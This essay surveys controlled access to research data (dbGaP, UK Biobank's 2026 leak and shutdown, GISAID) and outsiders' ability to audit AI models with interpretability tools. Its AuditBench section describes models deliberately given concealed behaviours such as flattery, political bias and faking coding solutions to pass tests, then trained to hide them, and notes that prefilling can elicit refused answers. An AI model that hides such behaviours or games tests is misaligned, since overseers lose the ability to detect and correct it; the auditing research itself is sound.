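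NIH staff led by Dina Paltoo reported in 2014 that about 2,200 researchers had used the database by the end of 2013. The committees had approved roughly 70% of nearly 18,000 requests. That rate is hard to interpret because a single project could generate many requests, and applicants could correct a faulty request and resubmit it. Approval commonly took weeks, not counting the time the applicant's own institution needed to sign.

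In an early violation of the rules, a group led from Yale published a paper on the genetics of addiction before an embargo on the dbGaP data had ended, and withdrew it in 2009 for that reason. The embargo gave the scientists who had collected the data time to publish first. The rules therefore protected scientists' priority as well as patients' privacy, but embargoes of this kind also delay independent checks.

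In November 2018 the NIH reversed its decision and made most summary results open again, because it now considered the risk to participants low and the value to science and medicine considerable. For example, a doctor who finds an unusual variant in a sick child wants to know right away whether many healthy people have it. Institutions could still ask the NIH to restrict results from sensitive studies, such as those of small communities or stigmatized conditions.

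In the meantime, statisticians had worked out how the risk depends on a study's size and the number of markers it publishes, so the NIH could weigh a risk that had been new and hard to estimate in 2008. Nobody had shown that Homer and colleagues were wrong in principle. From 2014, outsiders could also use variant frequencies from about 60,000 people, which a consortium based at the Broad Institute put online. But for a decade, people who could not get an institution to sign an application could not see dbGaP's averages, and much of the caution behind that restriction turned out to be unnecessary.

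### A bar by country

The committees had always judged researchers and their projects, but since 4 April 2025 a researcher's location alone has been enough for a refusal. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from all the agency's controlled-access databases, citing federal rules on data and "countries of concern".

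Scientists had two days' notice. A spokesperson said the NIH was also ending projects already under way, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*. The databases cover cancer, Alzheimer's disease, mental health and other subjects, and scientists in China had heavily used one that holds cancer statistics. Researchers in Shanghai who doubt an American finding can still read the paper and any open summary results, but they can no longer rerun the analysis on the individual records, even if they have handled such records carefully in the past.

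The NIH has also set common security and operating standards for these databases, and in December 2025 it proposed revising its genomic data sharing policy to remove overlaps with the newer rules (NIH, 2025). Britain's largest collection had already closed to everyone when the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) set out in July how organizations should make human genomic data available to approved users.

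### UK Biobank's locked platform

Between 2006 and 2010, the British charity UK Biobank recruited 500,000 volunteers who gave samples, answered questions about their lives and agreed to let researchers follow their medical records. Starting in 2012, approved researchers could download the data without names, addresses or health service numbers, according to the oversight report the charity published in June (UK Biobank, 2026). Their institutions signed contracts that forbade sharing the data and required its deletion when a project ended, normally after three years. By mid-2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had downloaded data.

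The charity accepts researchers from universities, companies, governments and charities worldwide. Their institution must have a record of genuine health research and must not be in a country under UK, US or EU sanctions. Researchers must publish their findings and return their results for others to use, whereas outside evaluators of AI models usually work under confidential contracts.

Whole genomes for half a million people were too large to download, so in 2021 UK Biobank opened a cloud platform where researchers could analyse them. In 2024 it moved nearly all its other data there. Some AI developers now use a similar arrangement, called structured access, to let outsiders study a model without giving them a copy.

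The platform stopped users from downloading the original files but let them take away files of their own results, and nobody checked whether those files contained participants' records. On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, emailed UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that were free elsewhere. Three appeared to offer data on individuals, and one of these described records for all 500,000 participants.

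UK Biobank believes that in each case someone altered the data on the platform and then exported it as if it were results. One hospital blamed a postgraduate and another blamed a temporary employee. Neither was a registered user, and both had worked through a colleague's account. UK Biobank could not independently verify what the hospitals told it. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

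Vetting could not have stopped people who never applied for access. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that institutions must monitor how researchers use data after approving them, as well as reviewing them beforehand. UK Biobank did have monitoring, but it learned of the sales only from the tip.

On 23 April the charity shut the platform and told 28,582 researchers by email. It expected to reopen the platform in early May. Some users warned that they would miss thesis deadlines and research milestones. The charity's chief executive, Collins (2026), later promised in *UKB-RAP* that access would return in stages from September, but only for researchers and institutions that had met all their obligations. He announced on 22 October that an independent security company had found the platform sound, but that the government and the bodies controlling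 national health data still had to approve its reopening, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites local users to a meeting about the staged reopening on 16 December. UK Biobank also stopped taking applications for new projects and hopes to accept them again in late 2026.

At first, returning researchers will not be able to export any results. Staff will then check a limited number of files by hand until an automated system is ready in 2027. UK Biobank estimates that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time employees. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, called the end of participant-level downloads the most important change because the old arrangement relied on trust.

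The copies that researchers had already downloaded are harder to deal with. About 1,500 institutions had been allowed to download data before the 2024 change, and about 700 have failed to confirm that they deleted their copies. Journals commonly ask scientists to publish their analysis code so that others can check it, and some leaks occurred when scientists accidentally uploaded participants' data along with the code. The oversight committee also wants an urgent review of AI models trained on participants' records, because users might be able to prompt such a model to reproduce those records.

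So far the known harm to participants is small. UK Biobank knows of no case of anyone identifying a participant without that person's help, and by 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 people it could contact had confirmed their withdrawal. The harm to science is easier to see. Because nearly all the data was on one platform, closing it stopped thousands of teams at once from repeating each other's analyses. The shutdown could not reach only the scattered downloads that had worried the committee. About 1,200 unfinished projects still held such copies and could presumably carry on.

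### GISAID and the power to suspend users

GISAID, the main database for influenza and coronavirus sequences, restricts access more to protect the laboratories that supply the data than to protect patients. It opened in 2008, after Indonesia had stopped sharing bird flu samples in protest that foreign laboratories and vaccine companies used them and gave Indonesia little in return. Anyone can register for free, but users must give their real names, credit the laboratories that supplied the data, try to collaborate with them and not pass the data on.

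Laboratories around the world shared more than 15 million coronavirus sequences through GISAID. Its defenders take this as proof that many would have withheld their data under a rule like Bermuda's, which gives contributors no control over how others use their work. But hundreds of scientists signed an open letter in 2021 calling for fully open databases, because GISAID's ban on resharing data makes it hard to publish a complete analysis that others can repeat.

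The sharpest dispute came in March 2023, when an international group of scientists found sequences that Chinese researchers had uploaded to GISAID. The sequences came from swabs of the Wuhan market where many of the first known COVID-19 patients had worked or shopped. Some swabs that had tested positive for the virus also contained DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. After the group contacted the Chinese researchers, the sequences were no longer visible on GISAID. The group published its analysis anyway, and GISAID suspended the accounts of the group's members.

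GISAID replied that the group had broken the access agreement by publishing first, knowing that the Chinese researchers' paper was under review. The scientists denied this and said they had offered to collaborate. The following month, *Science* reported that other researchers complained of losing access without understanding why, and that some were afraid to criticize GISAID because their work depended on it. GISAID has maintained that it enforces terms every user accepts, and that laboratories share data because it does.

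If contributors expect others to publish their data first, some will stop sharing it, and nobody else will be able to check it. But the operators of GISAID wrote the terms, judged whether the group had broken them and imposed the penalty. The data were relevant to the origin of a pandemic, and the rule favoured the researchers whose earlier account the outsiders wanted to test. With an independent appeals body, GISAID could have protected contributors' credit without leaving critics dependent on its goodwill.

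### Who can still check

| Data | Who can get it | Where they use it | Who can cut them off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project sequence | Anyone | On their own copy | Nobody |
| NIH summary results since 2018 | Anyone, except for sensitive studies | On their own copy | The NIH, but only for new downloads |
| NIH individual records | Approved researchers outside the listed countries | Often on their own copy | The NIH, which relies on users to delete copies |
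| UK Biobank records since 2024 | Approved researchers at recognized institutions | Almost always on UK Biobank's platform | UK Biobank, for everyone at once |
| GISAID sequences | Registered users who accept its terms | On their own copy | GISAID's operators, but only for new downloads |

Controlled access still let many people check results. Tens of thousands of researchers had access to UK Biobank before it closed, whereas only a handful of outside groups have had deep access to a leading closed AI model. Applicants to dbGaP or UK Biobank also had to meet published conditions, and the scientists whose findings they wanted to test could not veto their applications.

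Controlled access had more effect on who could check the results. Someone employed by a recognized university or company can get access after some delay. A journalist, a patients' group or a retired statistician usually can't, because no institution will sign for them, and since 2025 whole countries have had no access to the NIH's individual-level records. There is no record of the people who never apply, so nobody can say how many errors they would have found. Full openness isn't always the right comparison, though, because many volunteers would probably not have given their medical records to a project that posted them online, and without the volunteers there would have been no results to check.

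The NIH came closest to a good balance with summary results, where it set access according to the sensitivity of the data and revised its rules as the evidence changed. This was possible because any harm from releasing genetic data falls on the people whose data is released. When the NIH closed its tables in 2008, it could not retrieve copies already downloaded, but it could protect the volunteers in every later study. Closing the download page for an AI model protects far fewer people, because the possible victims are mostly strangers who never agreed to take part in anything, and a single surviving copy can be enough to harm them.

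## Free interpretability tools and the models they cover

To study an AI model they have downloaded, researchers first need tools that turn its activations into something readable, and a full set can cost far more to make than a small laboratory can afford. Several AI companies now give such tools away. On 19 December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for its open-weight Gemma 3 language models and called it the largest release of its kind by an AI lab so far. A free tool helps only those who can run the model it was made for, so its value for oversight depends on which models it covers.

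### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single unit in a model usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand the model by watching individual units. The likely reason, according to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), is that models represent many more concepts than they have units, so each unit has to help represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to separate these concepts.

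McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper on the release, describe how they made theirs. They first ran text through Gemma 3 and recorded its activations at three places in every layer. The activations at one place, for one word of the text, form a list of numbers, x. They then trained an autoencoder for each place. Its encoder turns x into a much longer list, f(x), whose entries are the features, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

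f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each W is a table of weights and each b is a list of offsets, and training adjusts them all. The function σ sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, so most features are inactive at any moment. Each column of W_dec is one feature's pattern of activations. The rebuilt activation, x̂, is the sum of the active features' patterns, each multiplied by the feature's strength, plus the offset.

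Training adjusts these numbers to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the number of active features multiplied by a weight, λ, that the researchers choose. For example, if λ = 0.1, using 50 features to rebuild x with a squared error of 4 gives a loss of 4 + 5 = 9, while using 20 features with a squared error of 6 gives a loss of 6 + 2 = 8, so training favours the second option even though it is less accurate. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once, and its output would be no easier to read than the original activations. McDougall and colleagues mostly used a variant that penalizes any departure from a target number of active features, with targets from 10 to 150 out of totals of about 16,000 to a million.

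At this stage a feature is identified only by a number. To label it, software collects passages in which the feature is active and others in which it is not, and a language model proposes a description, such as "online scams and fraudulent emails". McDougall and colleagues tested the descriptions automatically by giving a model a description and a shuffled set of passages and asking it to pick the ones in which the feature was active. Scores were slightly higher for features that are rarely active.

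Researchers can also test a label by changing the feature. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models mixing Chinese into its answer to an English question. The company's researchers found a strongly active feature for Chinese text, and when they suppressed it, the model answered entirely in English.

An autoencoder never reconstructs a model's activations exactly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the error of 44 published autoencoders. Two from the first Gemma Scope, made for a 2-billion-parameter model, left about 23% and 19% of the variation in the activations unexplained, with averages of 38 and 76 active features respectively. An auditor who finds no feature for deception therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception, because the autoencoder may have missed it.

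### Tracing an answer through the model

An autoencoder shows what a model represents at one place but not how that representation arose, which researchers study with transcoders. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which carries information from earlier words to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each word. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, y, from a small number of active features. Its reconstruction error is ‖y − ŷ‖², where ŷ is the prediction. Gemma Scope 2 also includes "skip" transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output, so the features only need to account for what that path misses. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature in one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

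An attribution graph uses the transcoders for every layer to map how a model arrived at one word of one answer. Researchers at Anthropic developed the method, and Hanna and colleagues made a free program for it, circuit-tracer, which Anthropic released in May 2025. The procedure has four steps:

1. The program runs a prompt through the model and records which transcoder features are active.
2. It holds the attention patterns fixed at their values for this prompt, along with a few other parts of the calculation. Each feature's input is then a simple weighted sum of what came before, and the program can calculate exactly how much each feature contributes directly to every later feature and to the likeliest answers.
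3. It removes the weaker features and connections, because the full graph is too dense to read.
4. The researcher labels and groups the remaining features, then changes some of them to test whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

Anthropic had found that its own models complete the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" through an intermediate step, Texas. Hanna and colleagues found the same step in Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model. They then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and raised the California features to ten times their original strength. The model's most likely answer changed from Austin (44% probability) to Sacramento (30%).

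The method has several weaknesses. Each graph explains one prompt, and Hanna and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to combine many graphs into an account of how a model does a task in general. People still do much of the labelling by hand. Because the program holds attention fixed, the graph can't show why the model drew on one earlier word rather than another. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, has since added attention to the graphs for one small Qwen model, according to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026). Whatever the transcoders fail to predict enters the graph as an unlabelled error, and when these errors are large, the graph may miss the mechanism that matters.

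Publishing the tools also lets other people look for faults in them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined free transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, including those in Gemma Scope 2, and found that many of their features are "neurons in disguise". This suggests that the transcoders separate concepts less well than researchers had hoped.

### Who could have made Gemma Scope 2

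Gemma Scope 2 covers all five sizes of Gemma 3 (270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters), in both the base and chat-tuned versions. Every layer has autoencoders and transcoders. Only the two smallest sizes have cross-layer transcoders, whose parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers.

Google DeepMind's announcement *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, enough to fill 5,500 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, and that the trained tools have more than a trillion parameters in total. That is at least 37 times as many parameters as the largest model they describe.

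Few universities could have paid for all this, but smaller groups have made less extensive sets. The table compares four sets, using details from *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which introduced the last one listed.

| Tools | Maker | Models covered | Text used in training | Coverage of each layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3, basic and chat | Google's own | Three places, plus transcoders |
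| Qwen-Scope | Alibaba | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, mostly basic | Alibaba's own | One place |
| Llama Scope | OpenMOSS | Llama 3.1 8B | Public | Three places, plus transcoders |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | A separate research team | Qwen3, chat | Public | Three places |

A university team could therefore train autoencoders for every layer of a model with 8 billion parameters. Individuals have also trained them for models with up to 32 billion parameters, though often for only one layer near the middle. Google's resources mainly allowed complete coverage, so a researcher who doesn't know where in a model to look can search all of it.

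Qwen-Scope is less useful to an auditor than its size suggests. Alibaba released 14 groups of autoencoders for seven models, but only one of those models is a chat version, and the public mostly uses chat versions. Outsiders also can't remake Google's or Alibaba's tools exactly, because both companies trained them on private text. The Qwen3-Instruct set was trained on public text, partly to avoid this problem.

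Once a set of tools exists, using it takes little work. Google released Gemma Scope 2 under a licence that lets anyone use and adapt it with credit. The download page for one model's tools, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, gives a few lines of code for loading them. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, uses Gemma Scope 2 to study what fine-tuning changes inside a model. A small team can start on a question like this without first recording petabytes of activations.

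These tools probably add little for people who want to misuse a model. McDougall and colleagues say one possible use is finding new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. But anyone who can apply Gemma Scope 2 already has Gemma's weights and can more simply remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

### Free websites and shared computers

People who can't program can use many of these tools on Neuronpedia, a website that former Apple engineer Johnny Lin created. A visitor can look up a feature, read the passages that activate it, strengthen or weaken it during a chat, or generate an attribution graph. By January 2026 the site had pages for more than 64 million features from Gemma Scope 2 (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). The site also hosts tools from Anthropic, Alibaba, OpenAI, universities,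 nonprofit groups and individuals.

Neuronpedia's supporters include several charitable funds and Anthropic. Independent researchers depend on a service that an AI company helps pay for, although the code is public and others could run a copy.

In May 2026 Neuronpedia began offering a newer tool from Anthropic that describes activations in ordinary English, but free use is limited. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) set the default limit at 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens (words or pieces of words). That comes to 1,920 tokens an hour, so examining every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take more than five hours. Researchers can ask for a higher limit by email.

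circuit-tracer also runs on modest equipment. Hanna and colleagues designed it so that Gemma 2 2B fits on the free processors that Google lends through its Colab service, which have about 15 GB of memory. The first version could handle models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier public programs had stopped at 2 billion. Since January 2026, users have been able to adapt it to nearly any open-weight language model, provided that someone has trained transcoders for it.

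Researchers who want to study a much larger model can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service that Northeastern University developed with $9 million from the US National Science Foundation. It uses DeltaAI, a computing cluster in Illinois, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. Researchers use NNsight, a free software library, to write experiments that record or change chosen activations. NDIF runs each experiment on a loaded copy of the model that many researchers share, then returns the results. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among the available models, so a student can examine its activations without having the eight or more processors needed to run it.

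NDIF resembles UK Biobank's platform in that many teams depend on one set of computers, but losing NDIF would do less damage. When UK Biobank closed its platform, most researchers lost the data. If NDIF shut down, its users would lose free computing time, but anyone with enough money could still download the same models and continue elsewhere.

### The hardware for larger models

The memory needed for a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with 27 billion parameters at 16 bits needs 54 GB, so it fits on one processor with 80 GB of memory and leaves 26 GB for activations and tools. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters would need 1.4 TB, or 17.5 times the memory of one such processor, even with its weights rounded to 4 bits, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

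| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | 80 GB processors, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 16 | 4 GB | 1 |
| 27 billion | 16 | 54 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | 16 | 140 GB | 2 |
| 405 billion | 8 | 405 GB | 6 |
| 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,400 GB | 18 |

Solaiman and colleagues used a price of about $25,000 for each H100 chip, at which 18 would cost $450,000. Since servers usually hold eight, a laboratory might have to buy 24, for $600,000. It could rent them for a short study. These figures cover only the chips needed to hold the weights. Activations also take up memory, and a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model itself. circuit-tracer saves memory by keeping a large part of the transcoders on disk until they are needed.

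The laboratory would probably also have to make its own tools. The largest model with autoencoders on Neuronpedia is Llama 3.3 70B, and almost no one outside the largest companies could make a set as complete as Gemma Scope 2 for a model 40 times that size.

Some newer methods need much less computation. One of them, Anthropic's Jacobian lens, estimates from a sample of text how activations in each layer tend to influence the words a model produces later, and uses this to list the words the model is "poised" to say. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, found that ten short prompts seemed to be enough to set up the lens, and considered this practical even for the most capable models (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In the month the lens came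 out, Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* offered ready-made versions for 36 models, the largest a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

### What the companies keep

Anthropic publishes its methods but not the weights of Claude, its main family of models. The tool that describes activations in English is an example. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) made it from two copies of the model under study. The first copy writes a short description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that let the second rebuild the activation accurately.

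Anthropic's researchers trained these pairs for three Claude models and used them to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model had sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it produced any Russian. The researchers therefore searched the training data and found prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

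Anthropic released the code and trained pairs for popular open-weight models, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, but no pairs for Claude. Google's free tools likewise cover Gemma but not Gemini, its main commercial family. Nanda wrote that he would like to build a Jacobian lens for auditing Gemini, but people outside Google can't build one.

Releasing the Claude tools alone would help outsiders very little, because they also need Claude's activations, which only someone running the weights can record. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that outsiders cannot study the internal mechanisms of closed models at all. With an open-weight model they sometimes can, but may also need the training data or code. In the case of the Russian answers, for example, an outside group with the weights could have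 found the mistaken representation of the user, but it would have needed the training data to find the cause.

The companies' free tools therefore do spread methods and skills for studying AI, as the companies claim, and let outsiders study any open-weight model that the tools cover. Outsiders can also use the tools to test some of the companies' scientific claims on other models. But the tools don't give a regulator worried about Claude or Gemini any direct way to inspect either model.

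### From small models to the largest ones

Research on small open models would still help with oversight of closed ones if its findings carried over. The evidence is encouraging for some basic mechanisms. The two-step inference from Dallas to Texas to Austin appears both in Anthropic's models and in one with 2 billion parameters. Anthropic's Jacobian lens study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 among other models, and Nanda replicated its main results on the open-weight Qwen 3.6 27B. He accepted that models have an internal working space for intermediate results, but suspected that some of the finer details might not hold for other models.

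Planning seems to depend more on size. Anthropic found that Claude Haiku 3.5 chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of the same planning in the more capable Opus 4.6. When they changed the planned word from "rabbit" to "mouse" inside the model, the rhyme changed about half the time. Neuronpedia tried the same kind of tool on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, where it worked for simple concepts but could not reproduce the planning. That failure may have been due to the tool rather than the model's size, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which used free transcoders for the Qwen3 models, also links planning to size.

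Findings about the tools' flaws may apply across models better than findings about the models themselves. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested whether the public labels for features still fit when the text changes language, script or wording. It found the same main pattern in Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and a broadly similar one in a Llama model with different autoencoders.

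Most of these comparisons start with a result from a large closed model and look for it in a smaller open one. An auditor usually needs to reason in the other direction, from a small model that anyone can examine to a large one that almost nobody can. Google DeepMind extended its tools to models with up to 27 billion parameters, partly because some behaviours appear only at larger sizes, but the largest open-weight models are much larger than that.

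### Coding agents and the skill barrier

AI coding agents, which write and run programs from instructions in plain language, now do much of the work that used to require a specialist. Lin and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that building an interpretability tool or starting a research project is "often a matter of a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". This was their impression from running Neuronpedia, not a measurement, but they had examples. Zach Goldfine, who was still learning the field from a course, built software that directs an agent to repeat a published study on other models. A laptop is enough to run it if the models are small. His first draft took an Anthropic study of how models represent emotions and repeated it on six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

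Agents should help most with the steep learning curve and fragmented software that Lee and colleagues found were discouraging enthusiasts. In August 2026 Neuronpedia released the software that runs its site. In *Introducing*, Lin (2026) expects researchers to use it both directly and through their agents. The software uses the same names for the same parts of different models and recommends processors for a given job.

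Knowing whether a result is right still takes skill. The English descriptions from Anthropic's tool are easy to read but can include false claims. For a passage about a royal dynasty, for instance, the tool may name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and check important conclusions by other methods, which a beginner might not know to do. Lin and Chanin asked Neuronpedia contributors not to hand the whole task to an agent and paste back its output.

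While checking the new program's results on more than 50 models, Lin found several cases where other widely available tools gave incorrect outputs. A newcomer relying on an agent would probably have accepted the errors.

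## AuditBench: how much access to model internals helps auditors

Tools for reading a model's activations are useful in an audit if they help the auditor find faults that ordinary conversation would miss. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuditBench* on models in which they had planted faults, so they knew what the auditor should find in each one.

### How the experiment worked

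The researchers, nearly all from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, fine-tuned copies of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. They gave each copy one of 14 behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, show up in almost every conversation, while others appear only in certain circumstances. One model gives only praise to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally. Another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests check for.

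The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some copies on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that PRISM-4 behaved this way. Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to conceal it, using a milder method for half and a stronger one for the rest. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training make 56 models. The researchers also made versions from the smaller Qwen 3 14B, but their main results come from Llama.

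The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model working as an agent. It could always chat with the model under investigation and set that model's standing instructions. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if a separate AI judge found at least one correct. The researchers compared 13 configurations: chat alone, and chat plus one of 12 extra tools. They ran each configuration 16 times on every model, for 896 runs per configuration and 11,648 in total.

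This is a generous definition of success, because a real auditor with ten guesses would still have to work out which one was correct. All 56 models also had a planted behaviour, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

### What the investigator found

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It reliably found behaviours that appear in ordinary replies, such as flattery, but often missed those that need a particular trigger.

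The most successful tools gave it more control over how the model produces text:

- With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there.
- With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's.
- With text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text that has none of the formatting of a conversation.

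None of these methods helped when the investigator used it unaided, but they helped a great deal when the researchers added a second AI model that wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, ran them all and returned the results.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Access it needs | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unaided | Control over the text | 34.5–35.0% |
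| Prefilling with a helper model | Control over the text | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a helper model | Control over the text | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper model | Control over the text | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering | Ability to change activations | 22.3% |

Honesty steering, the least successful tool, adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations to push it towards honest answers. The researchers tested four other white-box tools: another form of steering; sparse autoencoders, which separate activations into readable features; the logit lens, which shows the words a middle layer already favours; and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

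Whether these tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Among models with the milder concealment training, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% when the model had learned the behaviour from documents, and left it at about 34% when it had learned the behaviour from conversations. Among models with the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

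Text completion with a helper did best on the models trained on documents, where it succeeded in more than 80% of runs. These models had learned about their behaviour from written descriptions and, unsurprisingly, reproduced some of that material when asked to continue a document. The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone on these models, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

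White-box tools had no advantage in *AuditBench*, even though the concealment training targeted what the models said, not their activations. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader found this surprising and called it a meaningful setback for using interpretability in audits. Another agreed, but thought it counted mainly against current white-box methods, since researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible.

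In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported a success rate of about 37% for chat alone. They later found that an error in the data for the stronger concealment training had taught some models to write the user's replies as well as their own. After they retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment, the figure was 35.5%.

### Why good evidence often went to waste

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator, by giving a tool's output to an AI judge and asking whether it pointed to the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the investigator's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

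Investigators often underused good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered unaided text completion, the investigator never tried it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the model being audited would probably have chosen anyway. The helper models handled these tools for the investigator, which is probably why they made such a difference.

Some tools also produced misleading evidence. Under honesty steering, models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on false leads. When the investigator read summaries from Petri, a free automated auditor from Anthropic, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. But Petri did help with one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, which the investigator found in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17.

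The third problem was forming the right hypothesis. For the model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoders found features for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The investigator did better when the evidence suggested an obvious next question. One model's responses were sceptical of AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific laws. In one version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With sparse autoencoders, it saw features related to AI governance, asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with either prefilling or text completion with a helper.

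A small group that downloads a free set of autoencoders may therefore gain little from them at first. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter their autoencoders' output in several stages before an investigator could use it, and even then the autoencoders helped little on average.

### Control over text as a separate kind of access

Prefilling, user sampling and text completion count as black-box tools because the auditor sees only text, but they need more access than an ordinary chat service gives. A chat service puts each message into a fixed format that marks who is speaking, then has the model answer as the assistant. Sheshadri and colleagues describe their chat-only configuration as similar to what most commercial APIs offer. Some closed services have allowed prefilling, but outsiders usually can't make a closed model write the user's messages or continue unformatted text.

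Developers have a reason to withhold prefilling, since it can also get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its responses, because they control the text that goes in.

A developer could also give auditors this control without publishing the weights or revealing any activations, simply by accepting unformatted text from approved users. AuditBench's results suggest that this would help an auditor more than any of the five white-box tools, at least with the helper models and investigator that Sheshadri and colleagues used.

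Other useful kinds of access also fall between chat and activations. For example, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that exaggerates differences between two models' scores for possible next words. An auditor needs those scores but doesn't need access to either model's internals.

Part of the improvement from control over text may have come from the number and variety of inputs, because AuditBench had no configuration in which a helper wrote large batches of ordinary chat messages. The best evidence that the control itself matters comes from the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. When it had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and the investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers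 had planted the behaviour. With chat alone, the investigator rarely succeeded, because it had to think of the trigger itself.

Open weights also made the experiment repeatable. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, investigator and code, and other groups have since tested their own methods on the same models.

### Planted medical biases

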